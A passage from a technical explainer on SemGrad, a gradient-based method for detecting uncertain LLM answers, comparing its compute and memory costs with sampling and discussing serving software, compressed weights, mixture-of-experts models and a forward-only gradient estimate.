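|---|---|---|
| SemGrad, all positions | 75 | 210 |
| SemGrad, chosen position onwards | 21 | 156 |
| Ten samples | 100 | 1,000 |

The current approach needs 50 token passes forwards and 25 backwards for the short answer, not much less than sampling. The split reduces this to 14 forwards and 7 backwards. SemGrad has a clear advantage on the long answer with or without the split, although Li and colleagues expect the score to be less accurate on long answers. These counts leave out the entailment model and the arithmetic for comparing positions in attention. They also don't translate directly into time, because a model scores all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to generate new ones in sequence.

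SemGrad takes longer on SciQ than on TruthfulQA for the same reason. Li and colleagues note that SciQ has longer questions and shorter answers, and their implementation takes time for every token of the question.

### Memory

An ordinary forward pass can discard most intermediate values as soon as the next step has used them. A backward pass needs many of them to compute the gradients, so the program has to keep them. Li and colleagues say this takes memory proportional to L × T × D, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of a hidden state. Sampling needs no backward pass, but each of the K samples needs a key-value cache, so its memory grows as K × L × T × D.

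This comparison, which seems to favour SemGrad by a factor of K, leaves out how many numbers each method stores per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. A backward pass typically requires storing three vectors of 14,336 numbers per token per layer, or 43,008 in total, for the feed-forward network alone. Recording one answer through all the layers can therefore take about twice as much memory as ten caches of the same length. Recording only the upper half of the layers takes about the same amount as the ten caches.

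Both amounts are small for short questions. At 16 bits per number, 50 tokens need about 140 MB for the feed-forward values in all layers and 66 MB for ten caches, while the model's weights need 16 GB. The entailment model in Li and colleagues' semantic entropy baseline has about 750 million parameters and needs another 1.5 GB. At 10,000 tokens, the feed-forward values need about 28 GB. Ten samples can share one cache for a long prompt, so sampling may need much less memory. Splitting the prompt at the chosen position would remove most of this disadvantage. Recomputing intermediate values during the backward pass would also reduce memory but take more time.

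The gradients also take memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, SemGrad's gradient has 61,440 entries. The gradient for the output matrix has about 525 million and takes 1 GB, and the gradient for all the weights takes as much memory as the model. To get only the squared norm, a program can process one layer at a time and add up the squares instead of storing the full gradient.

### Servers, compressed weights and very large models

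Programs that serve models to many users usually don't keep the computation graph that gradients require. Comments in the code of unitorch, a library that can run models through vLLM, describe vLLM as always in inference mode, and according to Smithery, NNsight cannot get gradients from it. An operator who uses vLLM would therefore have to run a second copy of the model in software that supports backpropagation and send it finished answers to score. The second copy needs as much memory for its weights as the first, but it can score answers later, or only those where a mistake would be serious.

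Compressed weights are less of an obstacle. Grünefeld and colleagues computed gradients on four models with compressed weights, three of them at 4 bits per weight. SemGrad treats the weights as constants, so a program only needs to expand them to ordinary numbers and backpropagate through the result. The meaning of a parameter gradient is less clear, because a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values and there is no ordinary slope with respect to it. Software can use the slope for the expanded weight or leave compressed weights out of the norm, and the score depends on this choice. Compression also changes the hidden states slightly, so it makes sense to remeasure the Semantic Preservation Score on the compressed model.

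Large models have to be split across many GPUs, and a backward pass has to send gradients between them in the reverse direction of the forward pass. Tools that only read or edit hidden states already work at this scale. *vLLM-Lens* reports completing an evaluation on the trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on four multi-GPU machines. The tool works only with the residual stream, the hidden states passed from layer to layer.

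Many of the largest open-weight models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the available feed-forward networks. Kamat and colleagues say it is an open question whether gradient detection works on such models. A gradient treats the choice of networks as fixed, so if a small change in the hidden state switched a token to a different network, the gradient would miss any sudden change in the answer that resulted. Li and colleagues' largest model has 12 billion parameters and uses the same networks for every token, so their results do not settle the question.

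### Estimating the gradient without a backward pass

Some tools let users edit hidden states but not compute gradients. A program can then estimate SemGrad by moving the chosen hidden state slightly and measuring how the answer's log-probability changes. Let f(s) be the entropy-weighted log-probability, with the weights held at their original values. For a direction *u* and a small step ε,

[f(s + εu) − f(s − εu)] / 2ε ≈ g · u

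where g is the gradient and g · u is its slope along *u*. Measuring every entry of g this way would take 122,880 forward passes for Llama 3.1 8B, but estimating its length takes far fewer. If each entry of *u* is randomly 1 or −1, the average of (g · u)² equals the squared length of g.

For example, suppose g = (0.3, −0.4), with a squared length of 0.25. Along (1, 1), the slope is −0.1 and its square is 0.01. Along (1, −1), the slope is 0.7 and its square is 0.49. The average is 0.25. (The other two possible directions are the reverse of these and give the same squares.)

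This estimates the L2 norm. SemGrad uses the L1 norm, but Li and colleagues found a negligible difference between the two. The program can edit all 15 layers in the same pass if it adds the change to the hidden state at each layer. Overwriting the hidden state would erase the effect of the edits in lower layers.

When the gradient is spread over many entries, the estimated norm is typically off by about 25% with 8 random directions and about 12% with 32. Each direction takes two forward passes. If the program reuses the cache and the lower layers, 8 directions for the 10-token answer take about 112 token passes, compared with 21 for an efficient backward pass and 100 for ten samples. The forward-only estimate therefore loses most of SemGrad's computational advantage, although its passes can run in parallel.

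Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can hide a very small step ε, while a large step may move the hidden state to where the slope is different. One check is to halve ε and see whether the estimated slope stays about the same.

Unlike SemGrad's single gradient, each forward pass gives the model's full distribution at every token of the answer. A program can therefore also measure how the probabilities of other answers change, which helped to expose the confident error in the three-token example.

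The program could also replace random directions with the differences between the hidden states of a question and its paraphrases. It would then measure sensitivity only to rewording, which avoids the objection that a gradient norm also counts changes of meaning. But if paraphrases are available, *ESI* can use them directly, with one forward pass per paraphrase and no access to hidden states. *ESI* is therefore the natural baseline for any forward-only version of SemGrad, but no one appears to have published a comparison of the two.
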